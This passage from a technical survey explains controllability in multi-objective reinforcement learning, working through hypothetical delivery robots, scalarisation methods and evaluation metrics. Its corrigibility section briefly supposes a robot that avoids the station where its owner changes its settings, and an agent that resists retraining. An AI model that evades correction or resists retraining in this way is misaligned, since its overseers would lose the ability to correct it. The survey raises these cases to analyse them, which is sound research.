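Proportion is the most questionable of the five. It only makes sense if every reward uses the same scale as the weights. It can also penalise a better result, since rewards of (0.9, 0.6) beat (0.7, 0.3) on both objectives but lie further from the weights. He and colleagues offset this by also maximising the weighted sum of the objectives. The environment may also not offer returns in the requested proportions. When fronts don't line up with the preference vectors, *PD-MORL* (2022) adjusts the vectors to fit the solutions.

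Requiring returns to match the weights conflicts with requiring low leakage. Suppose an owner changes the weights from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The second and third returns must then fall by a third to match, and Huang and colleagues would count both falls as leakage. An agent can't fully satisfy both requirements, so "controllable" is vague unless the author specifies which one applies.

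| | Right direction | Sufficient size | Little leakage | Task still performed | Returns in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de las Heras Molins and colleagues | Yes | Only "measurably different" returns | No | No | Optional |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues | Follows from proportion | Follows from proportion | No | No separate demand | Yes |

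The four requirements from Huang and colleagues are the most useful set for someone who has to use the robot. A policy that meets them does roughly what the user asks and can still do its job, and the user can find the exact weights by trial and error.

### Five imagined robots

The demands are easier to judge on examples. The table gives hypothetical speed returns for five delivery robots at three speed weights.

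| Robot | Speed at weight 0.2 | Speed at weight 0.5 | Speed at weight 0.8 | Delivers parcels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its weights | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Does the reverse | 9 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Responds up to a point | 3 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Responds but fails the task | 3 | 7 | 9 | No |
| Has inseparable objectives | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes |

The robot that ignores its weights is uncontrollable by any of these standards, but someone who looks only at its deliveries will find nothing wrong. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports a real case in which users requested particular routes. At large weights, a weighted-sum method regained the unsteered policy's success rate because it had stopped following the requests. Rank correlation is undefined for an agent that ignores its weights, since identical returns have no order. De las Heras Molins and colleagues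 leave those entries blank.

The reversing robot has the worst possible rank correlation, −1, but its owner is better off than the owner of the robot that ignores its weights, because anyone who discovers the reversal can enter (0.2, 0.8) to get what (0.8, 0.2) should have given. Swapping the weights works because there are two objectives and both are inverted. If there are three objectives and only one is inverted, there may be no such simple swap.

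The third robot speeds up as the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then stays at the same speed. This is a fault if the robot could have gone faster at 0.8, but not if 7 is the highest speed its motors allow. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that some of their agent's objectives levelled off in this way, and the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The fourth robot shows why controllability needs a separate requirement for task performance. Its speed changes in the right direction and by the right amount, but it drops its parcels as it races through the corridors. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes a milder version of this failure in an agent that collects fruit for achievement and batteries for energy. A moderate preference for energy helps the agent survive longer, but when the preference is too strong, it tends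 to gather the available batteries and then request help, which ends the episode early.

The fifth robot has punctuality as an objective instead of energy saving, and in its building every gain in speed brings an equal gain in punctuality. The same policy is then best for all weights, so a perfect agent looks exactly like one that ignores its weights. Because the two returns are always equal and the two weights sum to 1, any change in the returns that follows the speed weight goes against the punctuality weight. The two rank correlations therefore cancel out, and no training could improve the score. De las Heras Molins and colleagues list limits of the environment among the possible causes of low controllability, along with faulty rewards and faulty training. Controllability in their sense is a property of the agent, its rewards and its environment together, so a low score doesn't show which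 of them is responsible.

### Similar notions

Controllability is different from the quality of the Pareto front, which depends on the returns an agent can reach and not on which weights lead to them. If the robot that sprints, cruises and crawls at the right weights had those behaviours reassigned so that a high weight on speed made it crawl, its front would be just as good, but its owner would lose control. A controllable agent can also have a poor front. A robot with returns of (5, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 5) at the same three weights follows its owner's wishes, although Sprint, Cruise and Crawl respectively beat those returns on both objectives.

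In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can take it from any starting state to any other state in finite time. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models and image generators. It separates controllability, which is about the outputs a user can obtain from any starting prompt, from calibration, which is about whether the output follows the request. In one test, users asked for stories at a given level of formality and then gave feedback. With five examples in the first request, two four-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, could reach every level within five turns from nearly all starting prompts, but Qwen3 kept closer to the requested level. The reversing delivery robot is similar, since its owner can get every speed by finding the right weights. The literature on preference vectors uses "controllability" to mean something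 closer to what *GenCtrl* calls calibration.

Control theory also relies heavily on feedback. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) proposes controllers that monitor a generative model and correct it as it runs. A preference vector involves no such correction. If the robot turns out too slow, nothing adjusts the weights the owner entered unless someone measures the results.

Researchers can also steer a network that has no preference input by editing its activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it runs. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) does this with an agent in a maze that contains cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" from the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, found that several existing methods of this type fail on a small grid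 with two routes to the goal. Those methods compare activations from runs along each route, but the agent sees the same thing at the fork whichever route it takes, so the difference between the activations there is zero. Poupart and colleagues instead calculate which change in the activations would make the rewarded actions more likely. Steering toward the upper route raised its probability from 43% to 82%, and steering toward the lower route raised its probability from 57% to 83%. When steered to the upper route, the agent's average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps.

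The requirements for direction, size and task performance also apply to this kind of steering. A preference-conditioned policy is trained with thousands of weight vectors, whereas an edit is applied to a network that never trained with it, and someone has to work out afterwards how strong the edit should be.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the 2015 paper's conditions. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves.

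Controllability covers only what happens once the new weights are in place. A robot could obey every preference vector perfectly and still, when set to maximum speed, avoid the charging station where its owner changes the settings. The definition allows this, although the usual training gives the robot little reason to learn it, because the weights stay fixed throughout each episode and blocking a change earns no reward. An agent may also need corrections other than new weights. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons for updating a goal after deployment: the developers specified it wrongly, the system generalised wrongly from its training, or the developers' own preferences changed. A preference vector is meant for changed preferences, but a badly specified goal may require retraining, which an agent that obeys its weights could still resist. Conversely, a robot that lets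 its owner retrain it or switch it off at any time may still ignore its weights, in which case it isn't controllable in this sense.

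## How a perfectly trained agent would respond to its weights

An agent scores higher on rank correlation when an objective's return rises with its weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call this expectation natural but often implicit. A perfect agent would achieve, for every preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, the return vector $\mathbf{v}$ with the highest possible weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}$. Elementary algebra shows that even this agent would sometimes violate the expectation by lowering an objective's return when its weight goes up.

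### When a higher weight can't lower the return

Suppose the perfect agent achieves $\mathbf{v}$ under the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ under the weights $\mathbf{w}'$. Each return vector is the best available under its own weights, so

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}' \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{w}' \cdot \mathbf{v}' \ge \mathbf{w}' \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms gives

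$$(\mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w}) \cdot (\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}) \ge 0$$

For a perfectly trained agent, if we multiply each objective's change in weight by its change in return, the sum of the products is never negative. This constrains the objectives jointly but doesn't determine how the return on any single objective changes.

With two objectives, the inequality is nearly enough to show that raising the weight on speed cannot lower the speed return. If the weight on speed rises, the weight on energy saving falls by the same amount, and the inequality then requires the change in the speed return to be at least as large as the change in the energy return. If the speed return fell, the energy return would therefore fall by at least as much. The robot would then do worse on both objectives than with its old behaviour, so a perfect agent would not have switched. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior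 Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves this two-objective result for costs instead of rewards.

An axis sweep extends the result to any number of objectives. It raises one weight step by step and keeps the ratios among the other weights fixed. If energy saving always gets twice the weight of smoothness, for example, the two act as one combined objective, made up of two thirds energy saving and one third smoothness. Writing $c$ for the combined return, the score is

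$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} = w_1 v_1 + (1 - w_1)\, c$$

This is a problem with two objectives, so the speed return $v_1$ never falls during the sweep and $c$ never rises.

The same result has a geometric explanation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight, and that the perfect agent always follows the highest line. The best score is therefore a convex curve made of straight pieces. Its slope during a sweep is $v_1 - c$, which never falls because the curve is convex.

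### When a higher weight does lower the return

The guarantee no longer holds if the ratio among the other weights also changes. The table shows the scores of three hypothetical delivery policies under two preference vectors, whose weights are listed in the order speed, energy saving, smoothness.

| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Smoothness | Score at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | Score at (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) |
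|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0 | **6.8** | 2.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | **6.0** |

The weight on speed rises from 0.2 to 0.3, yet the speed return drops from 6 to 0. The agent chose correctly in both cases. It first chose B mainly to save energy, and the speed was a side effect. When the owner moved most of the weight to smoothness, saving energy was no longer enough reason to choose B.

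In an axis sweep that raises the speed weight and keeps the weights on energy saving and smoothness equal, the perfect agent chooses C while the speed weight is below 1/7, B between 1/7 and 1/2, and A above 1/2. The speed return rises from 0 to 6 to 10, as the derivation requires. The energy return rises from 0 to 8 and then falls back to 0, although the weight on energy saving falls throughout. A sweep therefore guarantees the direction of change only for the return on the objective being swept.

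### The best possible rank correlation

Many tests draw the whole preference vector at random instead of sweeping one weight. If all vectors are equally likely, the ratios among the other weights are independent of the weight on speed, so a perfect agent's rank correlation can't be negative.

Two random draws are in the wrong order if the one with the higher speed weight has the lower speed return. Swapping the ratios of the other weights between the two draws gives an equally likely pair. By the sweep result, raising the speed weight while keeping those ratios fixed can't lower the speed return. So in the swapped pair, the draw with the higher speed weight has a return at least as high as the original low-weight draw, and the draw with the lower speed weight has a return no higher than the original high-weight draw. The swapped pair is therefore in the right order. Since every pair in the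 wrong order has an equally likely partner in the right order, Kendall's correlation is at least 0 over the whole population of weight vectors. Spearman's correlation is also at least 0, because the average rank of the return never falls as the speed weight rises.

Spearman's correlation can be well below 1 even for a perfectly trained agent. For an agent that chooses perfectly among A, B and C, the correlation for speed is about 0.66, and about 17% of the pairs with different speed returns are in the wrong order. A trained agent with that correlation in this environment might have nothing left to learn. A small sample of weight vectors could also give a lower correlation by chance.

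An agent that is only nearly perfect can slip even in an axis sweep. Suppose its score is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The same two inequalities, with this allowance added, show that raising the swept weight from $t$ to $t'$ can lower the return by at most

$$\varepsilon\, \frac{2 - t - t'}{t' - t}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 could lower the return by up to 1.1. A drop in return between two neighbouring weights is therefore only weak evidence of bad training, but the same drop over a wide range of weights is much stronger.

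These results apply to one agent in an environment that stays the same when its weights change, not to several agents that adapt together. In the Snake game used by de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 256 snakes share each environment. If they all receive new weights, each snake's opponents behave differently, which changes the returns it can achieve. For instance, the supply of remains to eat depends on how often other snakes die. The two inequalities then no longer compare the same options, so the negative scores in Snake don't prove that training was faulty.

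### Plateaus and jumps

In the sweep over A, B and C, the perfect agent changes its behaviour at only two points. The owner can raise the speed weight from 0.15 to 0.49 without changing what the agent does, and then a slight further increase adds 4 points of speed. An owner who expects behaviour to change gradually with the weight might conclude that the agent is broken.

How a perfectly trained agent responds to its weights depends on the shape of the set of achievable returns. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, if there are finitely many states and actions and the policy may choose actions at random. Maximizing a weighted sum of the returns selects the point in the set that lies furthest in the direction of the weights, which is almost always a corner. As the weights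 change, the selected point stays at the same corner for a while and then jumps to another.

At the weights where the agent switches, different return vectors tie. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing such a tie. But people don't choose weights at random, and a natural choice such as (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) produces a tie between A and B, which both score 5.

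In some environments, the perfect response changes gradually instead of jumping. For example, if a robot can adjust its speed continuously, the front may be a smooth curve. On a front shaped like a quarter circle of radius 1, the first return is about 0.24, 0.71 and 0.97 when its weight is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Good policies that no weighted sum selects

The earlier robot with only two objectives, speed and energy saving, has Sprint (9, 2), Cruise (7, 6) and Crawl (3, 8) as its best policies. If it also had a policy called Stroll, with returns of (5, 6.8), Stroll would be on the Pareto front because none of the others matches or beats it on both objectives. But a perfect agent would never select Stroll. It would come closest to being selected at a speed weight of 1/3, where it scores 6.2 while Cruise and Crawl both score 6.33.

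Stroll lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from Cruise to Crawl. Researchers call a front with such dents non-convex. Yang and colleagues use "convex coverage set" for the points that some weighted sum selects. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that if the whole front curves inwards, only its two ends belong to that set.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with an inward-curving front of ten points. They trained a separate agent for each of eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. With weighted sums, the agents found only the two ends of the front: the nearest treasure, with discounted returns of 1 for treasure and −1 for time, and the most distant one, with 18.61 and −8.64. The best choice switches from the nearest to the most distant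 at a treasure weight of about 0.30, so the nearest is best under four of the eleven weightings and the most distant under the other seven. Better training with the same weights would not have recovered the other eight points.

Missing these points matters if an owner wants one of them. The 2014 survey gives the example of a mining company that can extract either of two minerals, or smaller amounts of both. The company may prefer to extract both because its clients want different minerals. But if the combined yield is too low, no pair of prices per kilo makes that option the most valuable, so a weighted sum can't express the company's preference.

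### What mixing policies changes

Dents disappear if the agent may mix policies. A robot that tosses a coin before each delivery to choose between Cruise and Crawl has average returns of (5, 7). It is as fast as Stroll on average and uses less energy, so Stroll is no longer on the front when mixtures are allowed. The survey shows that, in general, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select are enough to cover the whole front. Regular alternation can have a similar effect without randomness. In one of the survey's examples, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and alternating between the first two is better than always taking the third if the discount factor is above 0.5.

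Mixing doesn't give the owner finer control, however. Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weights if random choices are allowed, but many other policies may tie with it. At a speed weight of 1/3, Cruise, Crawl and all their mixtures score the same, so the weights don't determine which one the agent uses. At any other weight, no mixture of Cruise and Crawl scores higher than the better of the two. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe weighted sums as "less controllable" in such cases, even though in principle they cover the whole front.

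A mixture also achieves its returns only on average. Each delivery is still either a Cruise or a Crawl, which may not suit an owner who wants every parcel to travel at a moderate pace. A more serious objection, raised in the survey, is that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be unethical.

### The Tchebycheff alternative

Tchebycheff scalarisation (also spelled Chebyshev) uses the same weights differently. It starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, which combines the best return achievable on each objective separately, and usually adds a small margin. The agent then chooses the policy that minimises its largest weighted shortfall:

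$$\max_i\; w_i\,(z_i - v_i)$$

For the delivery robot, the ideal point is (9, 8) if we ignore the margin. The table compares the two methods at weights of (0.2, 0.8).

| Policy | Speed shortfall | Energy shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | Weighted sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 6 | 4.80 | 3.40 |
| Cruise | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 6.20 |
| Stroll | 4 | 1.2 | **0.96** | 6.44 |
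| Crawl | 6 | 0 | 1.20 | **7.00** |

Tchebycheff scalarisation selects Stroll here, as it does at any speed weight between 1/6 and 1/3. If mixtures are allowed, it instead selects the even mixture of Cruise and Crawl at these weights, because that lowers the largest weighted shortfall to 0.8. A similar argument shows that, ties aside, the return on the swept objective still never falls in an axis sweep.

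The method can also make a return change gradually instead of jumping. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose returns are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With a weighted sum, the first return jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when its weight passes one half. With Tchebycheff scalarisation and a negligible margin, the best mixture of the two actions has a first return of $0.2 + 0.6\,w_1$, so weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give first returns of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65.

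*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a smoothed version, which replaces the sharp maximum with a rounded one. With finitely many states and actions, each vector of positive weights has exactly one best return vector. As long as no weight is too close to zero, a small change in the weights can move that return vector only a limited distance. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, although the paper also trains networks with a method based on it.

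Tchebycheff scores are harder to train on than weighted sums because they don't add up over time. In an example from the 2014 survey, an agent earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, with an ideal point of (3, 3) and equal weights. The total matches the ideal point, so its penalty is 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives a penalty of 3.03 under the survey's formula, which includes a small extra term. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adds up one reward per step, so it can't simply use the Tchebycheff score as its reward.

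The ideal point is also usually unknown. Jiang and colleagues estimate it from the best results so far, so the target moves during training. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed Tchebycheff scores often make deep reinforcement learning unstable. They use a smoother version when the objectives pull the network in conflicting directions and a sharper one when they don't.

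Being able to express a preference for a policy doesn't ensure that training will find it, and the practical gains have been mixed. In Shah and Jeewa's treasure game, the Chebyshev agents found three of the ten points, only one more than the agents with weighted sums. In a second game, where agents collect three kinds of shapes, the agents with weighted sums found more solutions than the Chebyshev agents.

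### Equal weights don't mean equal importance

A weight sets how much each unit of an objective's return counts toward the total the agent maximizes. Equal weights therefore make one unit of each objective count the same, and the size of a unit depends on how the designer wrote the reward. In the battle arena game used by de las Heras Molins and colleagues, destroying an enemy tower earns 4.53 and gaining experience earns 0.00169, so at equal weights one tower counts as much as about 2,680 experience rewards. One experience reward counts at least as much as one tower only when the weight on experience is at least about 2,680 times the weight on towers, which happens in only about one in 2,700 uniformly random preference vectors.

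The ratio overstates the imbalance if experience rewards come much more often than towers fall. A perfect agent's response to its weights depends on how much each return can change over a whole episode, which a designer can't determine from the reward formula.

Changing the units of a return can change what a perfect agent does with the same weights. Suppose the delivery robot's designer measures energy saving in units ten times as large, so that the returns become (9, 0.2) for Sprint, (7, 0.6) for Cruise and (3, 0.8) for Crawl. The policies and their real consequences are the same as before, but the agent now sprints at every speed weight above 1/6, instead of only above 2/3, and crawls only below 1/21. The speed return still never falls as the speed weight rises. However, moving the weight between 1/6 and 1 now has no effect, and an owner who enters equal weights gets Sprint instead of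 Cruise. Tchebycheff scalarisation has the same weakness, because its shortfalls are measured in the same units.

Designers can rescale the returns before applying the weights. Jiang and colleagues rescale each objective to a range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best value seen so far. De las Heras Molins and colleagues mostly kept the original reward sizes in their games so that they could reuse existing training settings. Rescaling changes what counts as perfect, since the agent should now maximise the weighted sum of the rescaled returns. Equal weights then make going from worst to best on speed worth as much as going from worst to best on energy saving, which may not suit an owner whose robot is always close to a charger.

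## How controllability is measured

Testing a preference-conditioned agent produces a list of pairs, each containing a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the average return vector $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$ that it led to. Hayes and colleagues advise measuring the returns in separate test episodes, because a learned value function's predictions can be noisy or systematically wrong. The most common scores in MORL are calculated from the set of returns alone, without regard to which weights produced them.

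The table gives hypothetical returns for speed and energy saving from three delivery robots.

| Speed weight | Energy weight | Obedient robot | Inverted robot | Sluggish robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (2, 9) | (9, 2) | (5.00, 5.04) |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | (3, 6) | (6, 3) | (5.01, 5.03) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5.02, 5.02) |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (5.03, 5.01) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (9, 2) | (2, 9) | (5.04, 5.00) |

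The inverted robot gets the same five returns as the obedient one, but in reverse order. The sluggish robot responds in the right direction, but too little for any owner to notice. The fourth robot, which is fixed, ignores its weights and always gets returns of (5, 5).

### Hypervolume and sparsity

Hypervolume is the size of the region of return vectors that the front $F$ matches or beats, down to a chosen reference point $\mathbf{r}$:

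$$\mathrm{HV}(F; \mathbf{r}) = \mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in F} [\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. Measured from (0, 0), the obedient robot's front covers five vertical strips with a total area of 2×9 + 1×6 + 2×5 + 1×3 + 3×2 = 43. The inverted robot has the same front and therefore the same score. With more objectives, the exact calculation takes much more computation, so Huang and colleagues estimate the hypervolume by drawing 200,000 random points and finding the share that at least one return matches or beats on every objective.

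Hypervolume is popular because it is the only common measure that always gives a higher score to a set of returns that dominates another, as *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning objectives from human feedback, points out. But Hayes and colleagues object that its values don't correspond to anything a user cares about. One extra return at an extreme end of the front can raise the score a lot even if nobody wants it, while a useful return close to existing ones adds little. When they trained policies to run a dam, the expected benefit to users nearly doubled at one point in training while hypervolume rose by only 30%.

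They also consider hypervolume unsuitable when users' preferences are weighted sums, because it counts returns in the concave parts of a front. With the obedient robot, for example, no weighted sum would select (3, 6), (5, 5) or (6, 3) over both outer points, yet removing those three returns would lower the hypervolume from 43 to 32.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring returns. For each objective $d$, the evaluator sorts the returns on the front, squares the differences between neighbours and adds them up:

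$$\mathrm{SP}(F) = \frac{1}{|F|-1} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \sum_{i=1}^{|F|-1} \big(F^d_i - F^d_{i+1}\big)^2$$

Lower sparsity counts as better, since a dense front gives the user a finer choice. The obedient and inverted robots both score (15 + 15)/4 = 7.5. The sluggish robot's five returns are almost the same, so it scores 0.0002, which looks far better. *LEMUR* warns that in the extreme case, where a front has collapsed to a single solution, sparsity is low and so appears good. It therefore reports sparsity only together with hypervolume. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines sparsity differently, averaging the straight-line distances between neighbouring returns without squaring them, which would give the obedient robot 2.7 instead of 7.5.

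### Two meanings of expected utility

Expected utility takes preferences into account, but the name covers two different quantities. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed judging a set of solutions by its usefulness to users with different preferences. For weighted sums, the measure is the average score of the best return available for each preference:

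$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{best}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}\Big]$$

This suits a library of stored policies, where the owner can inspect the returns and pick the best one. The owner of a preference-conditioned agent enters the weights and gets whatever the agent does with them. The appropriate average is therefore the paired version:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{paired}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}\big]$$

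The obedient robot's best available scores at the five weightings in the table are 8.3, 6.9, 5.5, 6.9 and 8.3, which average 7.18. The inverted robot can reach the same returns, so it also gets 7.18. Its paired scores are 2.7, 3.9, 5.0, 3.9 and 2.7, which average 3.64, compared with 6.36 for the obedient robot's paired scores.

Whether expected utility can detect an inverted agent therefore depends on the version. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define expected utility with the maximum and criticise it for assuming that the agent always makes the best choice. That criticism doesn't apply to the paired version, which *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and Huang and colleagues use.

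The paired score still rewards general competence as well as obedience, so the robot that always cruises scores 6.5 and beats the obedient robot. Subtracting the paired score from the best-case score removes some of this effect, because the difference is what the owner loses when the agent picks the wrong behaviour from those it has learned. The loss is 0.82 for the obedient robot and 3.54 for the inverted one, but zero for the fixed robot, which has only one behaviour and so can't pick the wrong one.

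*On Preference Coverage Collapse* adds two measures of how much of the preference space an agent serves. For effective coverage, the evaluator finds the share $\rho_k$ of weight vectors for which each return is the best available and calculates

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\Big)$$

The obedient robot has five returns, but (2, 9) is best for half of all weight vectors and (9, 2) for the other half, so its effective coverage is 2. The second measure, abandoned preference mass, is the share of weight vectors for which the agent's utility is less than 90% of a baseline agent's. Unlike effective coverage, it depends on how good the returns are. Both measures are computed from the set of achieved returns, so neither shows that the inverted robot responds backwards.

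### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the direction of the weight vector with the direction of the return vector:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}) = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the returns and the weights equals 1 when both are in the same proportions. *PD-MORL* uses it during training to choose between actions. In its example, the weights are (0.9, 0.1), and the two actions have predicted returns of (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The second action has the higher weighted sum, 1.09 to 0.91, only because the second objective has a larger scale. The cosine similarities are about 0.75 and 0.12, so multiplying each weighted sum by its cosine similarity reverses the choice. De las Heras Molins and colleagues name Yang and colleagues among those who have used cosine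 similarity to measure controllability.

Averaged over the five weightings, the obedient robot scores 0.997 and the inverted one 0.635, so the measure separates them, but the fixed robot still scores 0.884. When all weights and returns are non-negative, the cosine can't fall below zero, and a balanced return vector is never very far from any preference. A high score may therefore come from an agent that ignores its weights.

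Adding a constant to the returns also changes the score. If each of the obedient robot's returns were 100 points higher, its score would fall from 0.997 to 0.894 with no change in its behaviour. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that the cosine doesn't show the direction of an error. At equal weights, (9, 2) and (2, 9) both score 0.844, so an owner can't tell from the score whether the robot is too fast or too slow.

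### Rank correlation and the ordering score

De las Heras Molins and colleagues therefore propose a separate rank correlation for each objective. For objective $d$, the evaluator ranks the tested weights $W^d$ from lowest to highest, ranks the returns $V^d$ in the same way, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho^d = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(W^d), R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\; \sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

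This is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the obedient robot on both objectives and −1 for the inverted robot. It is also 1 for the sluggish robot, since ranks don't reflect the size of a change.

Spearman correlation can favour an agent that gives the user lower utility. Suppose a robot has the obedient robot's five behaviours and always picks the one with the highest weighted sum. It returns (2, 9) at the first two settings and (9, 2) at the last two, and these two behaviours tie at equal weights. Its paired utility is 7.18, higher than the obedient robot's 6.36, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.87 because it repeats the same behaviour at neighbouring settings.

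The ordering score used by Jiang and colleagues mostly avoids this problem. The evaluator raises one objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps, draws the remaining weights at random, and records the return on that objective at each step. The score for one sweep compares this sequence $J$ with the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Spearman}(J, \mathrm{sorted}(J)) + 1\big)$$

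The final score is the average over all objectives and repeated sweeps. A sequence such as 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 is sorted, so it gets the full score of 1 despite its plateaus. A completely flat sequence has no defined correlation and needs a separate rule. Because a perfect agent's return on the swept objective never falls during an axis sweep, a score below 1 suggests imperfect training. This inference holds only if the ratios among the other weights stay fixed during each sweep, and it is unclear from the algorithm's description whether new ratios are drawn at every step.

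An ordering score of 0.5 means that weights and returns are unrelated, as does a Spearman's correlation of 0. An ordering score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.4.

### Slopes, leakage and selectivity

Huang and colleagues measure the size of the response with an axis sweep that takes the weight $\alpha$ on objective $k$ through $M$ values. They calculate the average slope of the return $J_j$ on every objective $j$ and arrange the results in a table called the Preference Reward Responsiveness (PRR) matrix:

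$$\mathrm{PRR}[j][k] = \frac{1}{M-1}\left(\frac{\Delta_1 J_j}{\Delta_1 \alpha} + \dots + \frac{\Delta_{M-1} J_j}{\Delta_{M-1} \alpha}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ stands for the change from the $i$th point of the sweep to the next. The entry $\mathrm{PRR}[k][k]$, called Self-PRR, is the responsiveness of objective $k$ to its own weight. Cross-PRR measures leakage, as the average size of the other slopes in the same sweep, ignoring their signs:

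$$\text{Cross-PRR}_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} \big|\mathrm{PRR}[j][k]\big|$$

Selectivity is the mean Self-PRR over all objectives divided by the mean Cross-PRR. Rank accuracy is the share of all pairs of points in a sweep in which the point with the higher weight also has the higher return. It ignores the size of the change, and an agent whose returns varied at random would score 0.5.

In the experiments the sweep has 15 evenly spaced weights from 0.05 to 0.95. With even spacing, every return between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

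$$\mathrm{PRR}[j][k] = \frac{J_j(\text{last}) - J_j(\text{first})}{\alpha_{\text{last}} - \alpha_{\text{first}}}$$

The 13 returns in between have no effect on the slope. A robot with speed returns of 2, 8, 1, 7 and 9 has the same Self-PRR as the obedient robot, (9 − 2)/0.8 = 8.75, though its owner would find it very hard to steer. Rank accuracy uses all the points and would show the problem, since 3 of the 10 pairs are in the wrong order.

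Leakage can go undetected in the same way, and rank accuracy doesn't reveal it because it covers only the swept objective. In the earlier sweep over policies A, B and C, the energy return rose from 0 to 8 and then fell back to 0 as the weight on speed increased. The slope for energy is zero, so Cross-PRR records no leakage onto energy, even though the energy return changed more than the owner could have expected. Evaluators could avoid this by also reporting, from the same data, the difference between each objective's highest and lowest return in the sweep.

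The table collects the scores of the four robots.

| Measure | Obedient | Inverted | Sluggish | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 43 | 43 | 25.4 | 25 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Best-case expected utility | 7.18 | 7.18 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| Paired expected utility | 6.36 | 3.64 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 | 1 | Undefined |
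| Self-PRR | 8.75 | −8.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Selectivity | 1 | −1 | 1 | Undefined |
| Rank accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

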